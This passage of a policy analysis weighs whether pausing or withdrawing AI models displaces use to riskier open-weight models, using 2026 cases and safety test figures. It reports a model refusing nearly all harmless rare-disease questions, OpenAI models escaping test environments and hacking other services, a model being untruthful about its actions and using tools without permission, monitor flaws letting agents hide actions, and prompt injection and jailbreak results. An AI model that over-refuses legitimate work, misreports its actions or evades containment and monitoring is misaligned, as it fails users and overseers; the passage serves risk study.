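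The evidence best fits a modest effect. Some Fable users probably tried GLM-5.2, and the suspension probably drew more attention to it. But the model's low price and strong performance, and the decline American companies were already experiencing, explain much of its success on OpenRouter. Neither the GitHub study nor the traffic figures show how much of Fable 5's usage moved to open-weight models, because neither tracks individual users.

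### The limits on GPT-5.6

The government also restricted OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Shortly after Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer for the model, according to Dawn. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, publicly criticized the idea of the government deciding who could use AI, but the company complied. It released the model more widely in July.

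Unlike the suspension of Fable 5, the restriction on GPT-5.6 didn't take away a model people were already using, and GPT-5.5 remained available. To measure displacement, a researcher would have to estimate how many people would have used GPT-5.6 in those weeks and what they used instead. The delay also kept most former Fable users from moving to what might have been the closest hosted equivalent. Even so, OpenAI's share on OpenRouter rose in late June.

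### Trust in American providers

The effect on trust could be larger than the effect on traffic in June, and much slower. A company that builds a product around one model risks losing access to that model overnight if a government intervenes. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that foreign governments and businesses will conclude from the Fable order that depending on American AI is dangerous, and will turn to the most readily available alternative, open-weight models from China. Paul Triolo, a consultant whom Gordon interviewed, expected companies and governments to consider models from France and Canada as well as China.

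Open-weight models have an advantage however long a particular suspension lasts, because nobody can recall them. Lifting the order did not remove the risk of another suspension, because the government had shown that it could act within hours and without publishing its reasons.

But the main figures that Graylin and Rosenwasser cite do not show that trust has fallen. They point out that Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2 percent of OpenRouter's traffic in late 2024 to about 61 percent of the traffic to its leading models in 2026. According to the blog post, four Chinese developers already had about two thirds of the traffic in the first week of June, before the order. Low prices are enough to explain most of that growth.

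Interviews provide some direct evidence of changing attitudes. Haitham Mengad, who runs a music startup, told Dawn that the suspension had been a powerful moment for seeing open models as an alternative. Oren Michels, who heads another AI company, said in the same article that large companies no longer buy from only one developer, but he was describing a change over about a year and a half. The research firm Forrester, which the blog post cites, expected Anthropic's direct losses to be limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses had built it into their systems.

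Anthropic's own decisions also affected its reputation. The blog post describes strong sympathy for the company on technology forums when the suspension began. By July 2, the day after Fable 5 returned, complaints about Anthropic's business strategy had overtaken anger at the government. Users particularly disliked the new usage limit and the switch to separate payment. This is an informal reading of online comments, but it suggests that the order may not explain every later loss of customers.

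Later traffic does not show that Anthropic's customers abandoned it. An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's *AI Model Rankings* gives Z.ai 7.4 percent and Anthropic 5.8 percent of requests in the week beginning November 2, 2026. These shares cannot be compared with June's, which are based on tokens. In the same rankings, however, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 alone processed about 7 trillion tokens in a week, more than the 5.6 trillion prompt tokens that all of Anthropic's models received in the last week of June. The November figure also includes answers, so the real increase was smaller. Z.ai's lead was not secure, since its requests had fallen 38 percent from the week before.

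The suspension may have a more lasting effect on how companies prepare for the next one. One analyst quoted in the blog post predicted "partial routing, not overnight replacement", meaning that developers would send some of their work to GLM-5.2 while still using other models. This moves little traffic while every model is available. But a company that has already set up an open-weight model as a backup can switch to it within minutes, so the displacement share could be much higher in a future suspension.

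## AI developers that pause or withhold models

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 on government orders, but AI developers also hold back models by choice. In 2026 OpenAI twice paused training of its most advanced models and canceled the release of a new one. Such decisions can displace AI development as well as use, because a less careful developer may take up the work that a more careful one has stopped.

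### When one developer's pause would backfire

The argument against pausing alone has three premises: demand for the work persists, rivals have the chips and staff to take it up, and their safeguards are weaker. Anthropic made this argument in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It wrote that if one company paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful companies would determine how fast AI advanced, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to study how to make it safe.

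When a careful developer pauses, total harm rises only if less careful developers take over enough of its work. Suppose two developers each do 100 units of work, and each unit causes 1 unit of harm at the careful developer and 2 at the careless one, for a total of 300. If the careful developer stops and the other's workload stays the same, the average harm per unit of work rises from 1.5 to 2, but total harm falls to 200. The total would exceed 300 only if the careless developer took over more than half of the abandoned work.

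For the largest risks, adding up harm in this way may be a mistake. If the main danger comes from the first extremely capable system, who builds it matters most. A careful developer with a six-month lead could pause for three months and still be first, but a nine-month pause would let a careless rival get there first even if the rival did not speed up.

A careful developer can also make its rivals safer by publishing safety research or setting standards that they copy. Losing that influence could raise total harm even if none of its work moved to them. But leading developers also help their rivals build more capable models, which could increase harm.

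### Anthropic drops its pledge

In its original policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models became more dangerous. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

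Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the pledge had always had an escape clause. At first it covered only an extreme emergency, such as a bad actor scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version let Anthropic lower its protections if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. Critics in the online discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had told them the policy was binding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, answered that his own writing on such commitments had generally discussed escape clauses.

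Version 3.0 still requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it must delay until its own protections are as good.

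Both rules are consistent with the displacement argument, because a developer with a long lead can pause without losing it, and work that moves to equally careful competitors does no extra harm. But neither rule applies when a developer is in a close race with careless rivals, which is probably the most dangerous situation.

Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so its policy change rests on a forecast. Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons for the change that have little to do with rivals: its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a danger threshold, governments had acted slowly, and some planned protections might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

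Williams and Freund think that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would also have been a credible warning and could have prompted governments and other companies to act. But they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. The old policy had also given Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had passed a threshold, since doing so could have forced it to stop.

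### An earlier case against pausing

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Nora Belrose (2023) responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. She argued that a pause would push research underground and into countries with looser safety rules. She also expected it to slow alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, because researchers could test their ideas only on older models.

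Some readers of *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* replied that a temporary pause could be a stopgap while governments negotiated stronger international rules. Belrose answered in the comments that a global pause was very unlikely, and that supporters of a stopgap needed to consider whether it would be worse than nothing if no agreement followed. Another reader thought the dispute depended entirely on whether other countries would join. Belrose opposed even a global pause because she thought the institutions needed to enforce it could lead to permanent tyranny.

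*Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* is more favorable to a global pause. It argues that a long, well-enforced one could reduce risk significantly if it also stopped production of some computing hardware. A pause on large training runs only in the West, with no limit on new hardware, would have more ambiguous effects. Chips would keep accumulating, so developers elsewhere could use them immediately and Western developers could catch up quickly after the pause.

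A pause may also help alignment research more now than it would have in 2023. One commenter on the 2026 open letter used to think that slowing down was pointless, but had been shocked by how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers. If agents make each month of safety work more productive, researchers could get more done in a six-month pause than before, but only if they can keep using the strongest models during it.

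### What OpenAI paused in 2026

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and gets rewards for success. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* adds that the company held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted a large one on August 28.

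OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, because the model could carry out cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first time a leading developer committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns. Astra came out in early September, but it refuses advanced security tasks such as writing working exploits, according to Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*. OpenAI plans to give vetted security specialists a less restricted version.

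Also in September, an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and late that month the company again paused training of its most capable models. A few days later it canceled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed safety tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). The model was better at long tasks without human help, but it was not always truthful with users about what it had done, and it sometimes used outside tools without permission. OpenAI said the cancellation was separate from the training pause and that it would build later GPT-6 models on the same base model, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*.

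| OpenAI's decision | What users lost | What they could still use |
|---|---|---|
| Two-week training pause, announced in August | No existing product, though later models may have been delayed | OpenAI's existing models |
| Slower release of GPT-6 Astra | Earlier access to Astra | OpenAI's existing models |
| Limits on Astra's cyber abilities | Help with advanced security tasks | Astra for other work |
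| Training pause from September to October 1 | No existing product | GPT-6 Astra and older models |
| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra | A model better at long tasks, but less honest | GPT-6 Astra and older models |

Nobody appears to have published data showing that customers or research moved to other developers because of these decisions. A large shift would be surprising, since OpenAI did not withdraw a product and the training pauses lasted only weeks. The limits on Astra's cyber abilities are the most likely to have displaced users, because someone who wants a working exploit has an immediate reason to try another model, and even a few such users could matter a great deal.

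The pauses also reduced harm that arises during development rather than through customers' use. OpenAI's models had attacked other companies while being developed, and stopping the training removed that danger immediately. It would return elsewhere only if another developer ran similar training with equally poor containment.

During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI resumed training on October 1 with internet access blocked and announced this on October 23.

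It is harder to say how much safer the training became. The day before that announcement, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

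OpenAI's short pauses weaken the claim that no company can risk stopping alone. Axios's *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers to players who would all gain from slowing down together but each have a reason to keep going. A company whose models hack other companies also has selfish reasons to stop, such as avoiding lawsuits and keeping customers' trust. Those reasons may be enough for a pause of a few weeks, but OpenAI's pauses are weak evidence about whether a company could stop for a year.

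### Rivals need chips

Rivals can take on a paused developer's work only if they have enough computing capacity. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI introduced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on several tests at a much lower price. A few days later, the company had to stop accepting new users because it was short of computing power, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. TVA's coal plants, by contrast, had spare capacity when its reactors closed.

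Moonshot planned to publish K3's weights on July 27, which would let other companies run the model on their own chips. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for an ordinary computer, so those companies would need a lot of specialized hardware too.

AI developers use many of the same chips to train models and to serve customers, so a rival that suddenly gains customers may have less capacity left to develop its next model. Over a longer pause, the rival can buy more chips with the extra revenue, and cloud companies can rent out the chips the paused developer no longer needs. The displacement share therefore probably starts low and rises with time. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.6, the break-even hazard ratio would fall from 5 to about 1.7, so a pause that is safe for a month could backfire if it lasted two years.

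### Followers learn from leaders

A pause can also slow rivals that learn from the leading developer, for example through distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation can produce similar abilities for a fraction of the time and cost.

On July 22, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology policy director, accused Moonshot of using large-scale distillation of Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research found that K3 called itself Claude in a significant share of its answers.

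The timing is a reason to doubt the distillation claim, because Fable 5 was available for three days in June and returned on July 1, only 15 days before K3 appeared. ASCII.jp's *中国AI「Kimi K3」、Fableを蒸留？* (2026) reports skepticism that Moonshot could have distilled it on a large scale so quickly, and notes that neither Moonshot nor Anthropic had commented. Chinese officials had called similar earlier accusations groundless. Researchers interviewed for *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations.

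K3 tends to call itself Claude, but this does not show that it learned from Fable in particular. It could have learned the name from older Claude models or from Claude's output that other people posted online. In February, months before Fable came out, Anthropic accused Moonshot of using fake accounts for more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude. It is more plausible that K3 learned something from Claude than that it depended on Fable.

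If followers depend on leaders, a leader's pause slows both. Suppose a follower can only copy the leader's models, and each copy takes six months. If the leader pauses for three months, the follower keeps catching up for a while, but its later models also arrive three months late. A follower that does all its own research loses no time. Most developers are probably somewhere in between.

This effect can reverse the result of the net-harm formula. Suppose a pause removes 100 units of harm, but rivals take over 30 percent of the work and cause four times as much harm doing it. They add 120 units, so total harm rises by 20. But if followers' existing work causes 300 units of harm and the pause slows that work by 10 percent, it removes another 30 units, and total harm falls by 10.

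Outsiders cannot distill a model they cannot use, so canceling a release cuts them off immediately, even if the leading developer keeps using the model internally. A training pause affects outsiders only later, by delaying the next model they could copy.

Distillation also complicates Anthropic's case for staying at the frontier. If Chinese developers train open-weight models on Claude's answers, each new Claude model makes some less guarded models stronger. Willison notes that Anthropic has called for a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A successful crackdown would reduce how much Anthropic's releases help its rivals, but also how much a pause by Anthropic would slow them.

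### Why the employees asked for an international effort

On July 28, 2026, employees of leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that AI could soon automate AI research and speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

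The letter asks for the means to carry out a pause if one becomes necessary, but does not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. It had 1,224 signatures a day after publication, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. An early count found that about 10 percent of Anthropic's employees, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google DeepMind's had signed.

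An international agreement could reduce displacement by leaving fewer developers to take up the work. If every developer with enough chips slowed down together, customers and investors could still want faster progress, but nobody outside the agreement could easily supply it. As thezvi noted, Elon Musk's xAI was conspicuously missing from the letter. If an agreement left out a developer of that size, some of the work could still move there.

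*Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a way for AI developers to pause together. If a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would pause, and other developers would be told and would pause related work. They would resume only after putting adequate safety measures in place.

Companies would find it hard to run such a scheme by themselves. Competitors that agree to slow down could break antitrust law, a problem that Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, mentioned when he signed the letter. They would also need to verify that rivals had stopped. Air samples revealed secret CFC production from thousands of kilometers away, but checking what a company is training in its data center would probably require access to its computers or records.

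## How much riskier the substitute AI models are

The studies of Fable 5's suspension looked at where users went, but nobody has counted the harm people do with hosted and open-weight models. Any estimate of the hazard ratio therefore has to come from safety tests.

For deliberate misuse, the ratio is roughly the product of two factors:

hazard ratio = compliance factor × capability factor

The compliance factor is how many times as often the substitute helps with harmful requests as the original model does. The capability factor is how much harm the substitute's help leads to, compared with help from the original. Suppose a hosted model helps with 10 percent of harmful requests and an open-weight substitute helps with 80 percent, so the compliance factor is 8. If the substitute's help leads to a quarter as much harm, the capability factor is 0.25 and the hazard ratio is 8 × 0.25 = 2.

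This assumes that people ask both models for the same things. It also leaves out what a provider does after its model answers, such as closing an account that shows a pattern of misuse. Counting these actions would raise the hazard ratio of a model that nobody monitors.

### How often open-weight models help with harmful requests

In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing center, published a comparison of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones. According to NIST's summary, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, about 12 times the American models' rate of 8 percent. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*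 gives ranges of 95 to 100 percent for DeepSeek and 5 to 12 percent for the American models, which would put the ratio between 8 and 20.

One of the four American models, OpenAI's gpt-oss, was itself open-weight, so the gap partly reflects how much safety training each developer did. The gap would probably have been smaller between gpt-oss and a hosted OpenAI model.

Later tests gave more mixed results. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model and ran it without extra filters, as someone hosting it privately would. They tested the American models with their public safeguards in place. They made 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorized purpose, then repeated them using whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests with and without the jailbreak, and the jailbreak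 tended to make its answers less detailed.

The same model never refused when testers gave it ten tasks from ExploitBench, a test in which a model tries to build a working attack from a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The tasks state no malicious purpose, and defenders do similar work. But an attacker can also leave out the purpose, so refusing only obviously malicious requests offers limited protection.

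GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models, and in more detail, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, so some of the extra detail may have been useless.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also found that safeguards barely interfered with tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. UK AISI and CAISI's later joint study, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not prevent the model from developing exploits or attacking a simulated network. The British results matter because the Commerce Department has a stake in the comparison. Howard Lutnick, who later signed the Fable 5 order, used the DeepSeek results to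 argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

Some open-weight models refuse much more. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the American company's first open-weight model refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests and fails to comply with 18.5 percent of harmless ones. These are the developer's own results, from different requests, so they aren't directly comparable with the 8 percent in the DeepSeek test.

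All these tests measure models as their developers released them. People who run a model themselves can remove its trained refusals, which UK AISI says is often easy. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

An open-weight model helps with nearly every request once someone has removed its refusals, so the compliance factor depends almost entirely on how often the hosted model helps. The factor is about 2 if the hosted model helps with half of harmful requests, and about 12 if it helps with 8 percent. Better safeguards on a hosted model therefore raise the hazard ratio of switching to an open-weight model, and also reduce the harm that restricting the hosted model could prevent.

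Suppose attackers send 100 harmful requests to a hosted model, and when it is withdrawn, 20 of those requests move to an equally capable open-weight model that helps every time. Withdrawing a hosted model that helped with 50 of the requests would reduce successes from 50 to 20, but withdrawing one that helped with only 8 would increase them from 8 to 20.

### How far open-weight models lag

A model that never refuses a request does little damage if its help is poor. Researchers usually express the capability gap between hosted and open-weight models as a lag, the time since a hosted model first performed about as well as a newer open-weight one. Using an index that combines many tests, the research organization Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged by an average of four months since January. CAISI (2026) estimated a lag of about eight months for DeepSeek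 V4 Pro.

| Source | What it tested | Open-weight model | Similar hosted model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability | Best available since January 2026 | – | 4 months |
| CAISI | Five fields, including cyber and mathematics | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | General capability | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
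| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| UK AISI | Long simulated cyberattacks | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The measured lag depends on the choice of tests. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro performs as well as models about two months old. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some non-public ones, which developers cannot train on, and V4 Pro did worse on several of them. But UK AISI thinks its own setup slightly underestimates open-weight models, because it did not try to maximize their performance. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly.

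A lag in months can also be misleading because hosted models improve in jumps. The average lag of four months corresponds to eight points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight months apart.

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. UK AISI's latest estimate of open-weight models' lag in cyber capabilities is 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. But the gap in general capability, which Epoch AI had earlier estimated at three months, has widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

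Lower prices can make up for some of the difference. UK AISI spent about $85 to run a long simulated attack with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Based on the developers' advertised prices, it estimated that a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could therefore run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus. The extra attempts help only if the model can complete every step of the attack at least some of the time.

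### When a weaker model adds little

Some harm increases gradually with capability. A somewhat weaker model can still write a convincing scam email, so its capability factor for that kind of harm may be close to 1. Other harm requires a model to pass a capability threshold. A model that completes nine of the ten steps needed to break into a computer may be of almost no help to an attacker without expertise.

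The joint tests of Kimi K3 show how much the capability factor depends on the measure. In ExploitBench, the most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. In "The Last Ones", a model attempts a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 computers, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. The table's figures come from UK AISI and CAISI, except for the leading American models' ExploitBench score, which comes from The Decoder.

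| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading American models | Capability factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 | 0.60 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 76.2% | 0.42 |
| Complete attacks in 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 | About 0.15 |
| Arbitrary code execution in 41 tasks | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The testers turned off the American models' filters to measure what the models could do. The comparison therefore suits the capability factor, because the compliance factor already accounts for safeguards.

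If an attack requires arbitrary code execution, these results imply a hazard ratio of zero for Kimi K3, no matter how readily it helps. The true value may be a little higher. Kimi K3 succeeded at none of the 41 tasks, but a success rate as high as 7 percent remains plausible, which would make the capability factor about 0.15. Someone with expertise might also complete the last step without the model's help.

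Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone gives it initial access. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success against a well-defended company would be less likely.

Thresholds also make the hazard ratio change over time. A restriction on a hosted model may work well while open-weight models are too weak, then backfire once they catch up. Suppose people cause 10 units of harm a month with a hosted model, and no open-weight model can do the same damage for another four months. Withdrawing the hosted model prevents 40 units of harm over those four months. After that, the people who have moved to an open-weight model start causing 15 units a month, 5 more than before. The extra harm cancels the benefit over the next eight months,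 so a withdrawal that lasts more than a year increases total harm.

How people use the lag also matters. UK AISI calls it preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest hosted models to fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities from models without the same safeguards. A restriction that also cuts off defenders, as the June 2026 order did by shutting off Mythos 5, wastes some of that time.

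### Ordinary users and people who intend harm

Most people never ask an AI model for help with a cyberattack, so the compliance factor is a poor measure of the risk when they switch. Their main risks are mistakes, loss of privacy, and attacks on the AI agents they use.

CAISI describes how an attacker can hide instructions in an email, website or code repository that an agent will read. If the agent follows them, it may send out private data or install malicious software. In the 2025 tests, agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents based on leading American models.

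GLM-5.2 did much better. CAISI tried 31 publicly available attacks, and none hijacked it. When an automated system searched for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the American hosted models. An ordinary user's hazard ratio therefore depends heavily on which open-weight model they choose, and a ratio from 2025 may be badly out of date.

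The ratio can be below 1 for privacy. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer sends no data to its developer, as UK AISI and Dawn point out. But if they use the model through an unfamiliar hosting company, they still have to trust that company with their data.

People who intend harm probably choose models differently from other users, but there is little evidence about which ones they use. The best-known cases involve hosted models. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude Code in an espionage campaign, presenting the work to the model as legitimate security testing.

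Published cases of AI misuse cannot show what share of attackers use hosted models. A provider can find misuse in its own records, but nobody keeps comparable records for models running on private computers. Published cases will therefore overrepresent hosted models, even if most attackers use open-weight ones.

An attacker might choose a hosted model because it is stronger and needs no special hardware, or an open-weight model because it offers secrecy and cannot be withdrawn. A skilled group could use both, asking a hosted model for the harmless-looking parts of a job and an open-weight model for the rest. Withdrawing the hosted model would make that job harder, even if the group carried on without it.

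Experiments could measure the difference more directly. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a March 2026 study in which two similar groups of novices attempted biosecurity tasks, one with access to several leading AI models and the other limited to ordinary internet search. Adding a third group of similar novices with only an open-weight model would show how much less that model helps them than the leading models do.

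### Harmless requests that safeguards block

Safeguards can also push away people with legitimate needs. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) gave Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 questions from eight medical tests. In one of them, RareBench, the model is given a patient's symptoms and must name the ten most likely rare diseases. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 RareBench questions, while the other three models refused none.

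The refusals extended to ordinary exam material. Fable 5 refused 17 percent of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam and 20 percent of questions about published research. Basic science made up 92 percent of the licensing-style questions it refused, compared with 45 percent of those it answered. When it answered, it was at least as accurate as the other models.

The researchers had told the model to act as a support system for a specialist doctor, and they wondered whether this wording had caused the refusals. They repeated the 1,115 refused questions in plainer language, and Fable 5 still refused 1,011. It refused nearly all the cases in a collection dominated by severe inherited metabolic disorders, but only about half in another. Okonkwo and colleagues present this breakdown as coming from the first run, with the original wording, but its figures add up to 1,011 refusals,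 so it apparently comes from the second.

Anthropic had said that Opus 4.8 would handle requests that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues, who used the developer interface, found no sign of this. All 1,945 refusals in the study carried Fable 5's name, though the name is not conclusive evidence of which model handled a request. Every refused RareBench question returned an empty answer, which would not help a doctor.

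These tests contain far more biology than most people's conversations, so they do not show how often a typical user is refused. Okonkwo and colleagues also ran each question only once and could not identify what caused the refusals.

A doctor whose request Fable 5 refuses could use another hosted model instead of an open-weight one. Opus 4.8 included the correct disease among its ten suggestions 57 percent of the time, and GPT-5 did 49 percent of the time. False refusals give people a strong reason to leave safeguarded services only when every good hosted model blocks the same work.

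That may be closer to the truth in cybersecurity. GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced security tasks, and the filter that Anthropic added to Fable 5 blocks some harmless coding requests. In CAISI's tests on ExploitBench, Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent with its filters off, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. But defenders without special access have to use the public versions, and when those refuse a task, a weaker model that attempts it is more useful to them.

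Defenders therefore have a good reason to switch, but there appears to be no published count of how many have switched because of refusals. Vetted access reduces the pressure on large organizations, which are more likely to qualify, so small security firms and independent researchers have the most reason to switch. If they do, the direct harm is small because their work is legitimate, but attackers can still exploit the flaws that a weaker model misses.

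### Three scenarios

The following scenarios use assumed displacement shares for harmful use to show how much the result depends on what a restriction covers. The first scenario resembles the suspension of Fable 5, but its figures are not estimates of what happened then.

In that scenario, a provider withdraws one model. Of its harmful use, 75 percent moves to a safeguarded predecessor with a hazard ratio of 0.8, 15 percent moves to open-weight models and 10 percent stops. Use of the predecessor causes 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6 of the original harm. The restriction backfires if use of open-weight models causes more than the remaining 0.4, so their break-even hazard ratio is 0.4 / 0.15, or about 2.7.

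The table also covers the withdrawal of every safeguarded frontier service, with and without government limits on open-weight models. Its last three columns show the net change in harm if the hazard ratio of open-weight models is 0, 2 or 5.

| Assumed restriction | Where harmful use goes | Break-even ratio | Ratio of 0 | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 75% predecessor, 15% open-weight, 10% stops | 2.7 | −40% | −10% | +35% |
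| All safeguarded frontier services | 60% open-weight, 40% stops | 1.7 | −100% | +20% | +200% |
| Those services and open-weight models | 15% open-weight, 85% stops | 6.7 | −100% | −70% | −25% |

Combining the compliance factor of 12 from the DeepSeek test with the four capability factors for Kimi K3 gives hazard ratios of 0, 1.8, 5 and 7. These ratios are only a rough guide to the possible range, because the two sets of figures come from different models and tasks. At 1.8, withdrawing one model still reduces harm, while withdrawing all the hosted services increases it slightly. At 5, both withdrawals increase harm. At 7, even the restriction that includes open-weight models increases harm slightly.

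The results for withdrawing every hosted service are sensitive to how much harmful use moves to substitutes. The break-even ratio would rise to 3.3 if 30 percent moved instead of 60 percent, and fall to 1.1 if 90 percent moved. But with a hazard ratio of 5, the withdrawal backfires whenever more than a fifth of harmful use moves, so it would still backfire even if the assumed 60 percent were much too high.

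When a provider withdraws one model, the most important assumption is the predecessor's hazard ratio. Raising it from 0.8 to 1 lowers the break-even ratio for open-weight models from 2.7 to 1.7. If the predecessor's ratio were above 1.33, the restriction would backfire even if nobody moved to an open-weight model. The ratio could be that high, because an older model may have weaker filters. Opus 4.8 answered every rare-disease question, including those that Fable 5 refused. Those questions were harmless, but the difference suggests that Opus 4.8's biology safeguards were looser in general.

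Attackers may also be more willing than other users to leave a company that safeguards its models. If 50 percent of harmful use moved to open-weight models, 40 percent moved to the predecessor and 10 percent stopped, the break-even ratio would be only 1.4.

Limits on open-weight models are harder to represent with one displacement share. They cannot remove models that people have already downloaded, so 15 percent is probably too low for attacks that GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 can already help with. A 15 percent share is more plausible for abilities that no open-weight model has yet. At a 30 percent share, the break-even ratio would be 3.3.

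Two results hold for almost any choice of inputs. First, if open-weight models cannot yet help with a type of harm, people who switch to them add none of that harm, so the restriction works until those models improve. Second, withdrawing one model while similar ones stay online has a limited benefit. In the example, it cannot reduce harm by more than 40 percent, because most users still use a model almost as dangerous as the one they lost.

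Restricting both kinds of model is least likely to backfire, but it would also block the most legitimate work, and these figures don't include that loss.

### Risks from hosted models and limits on open ones

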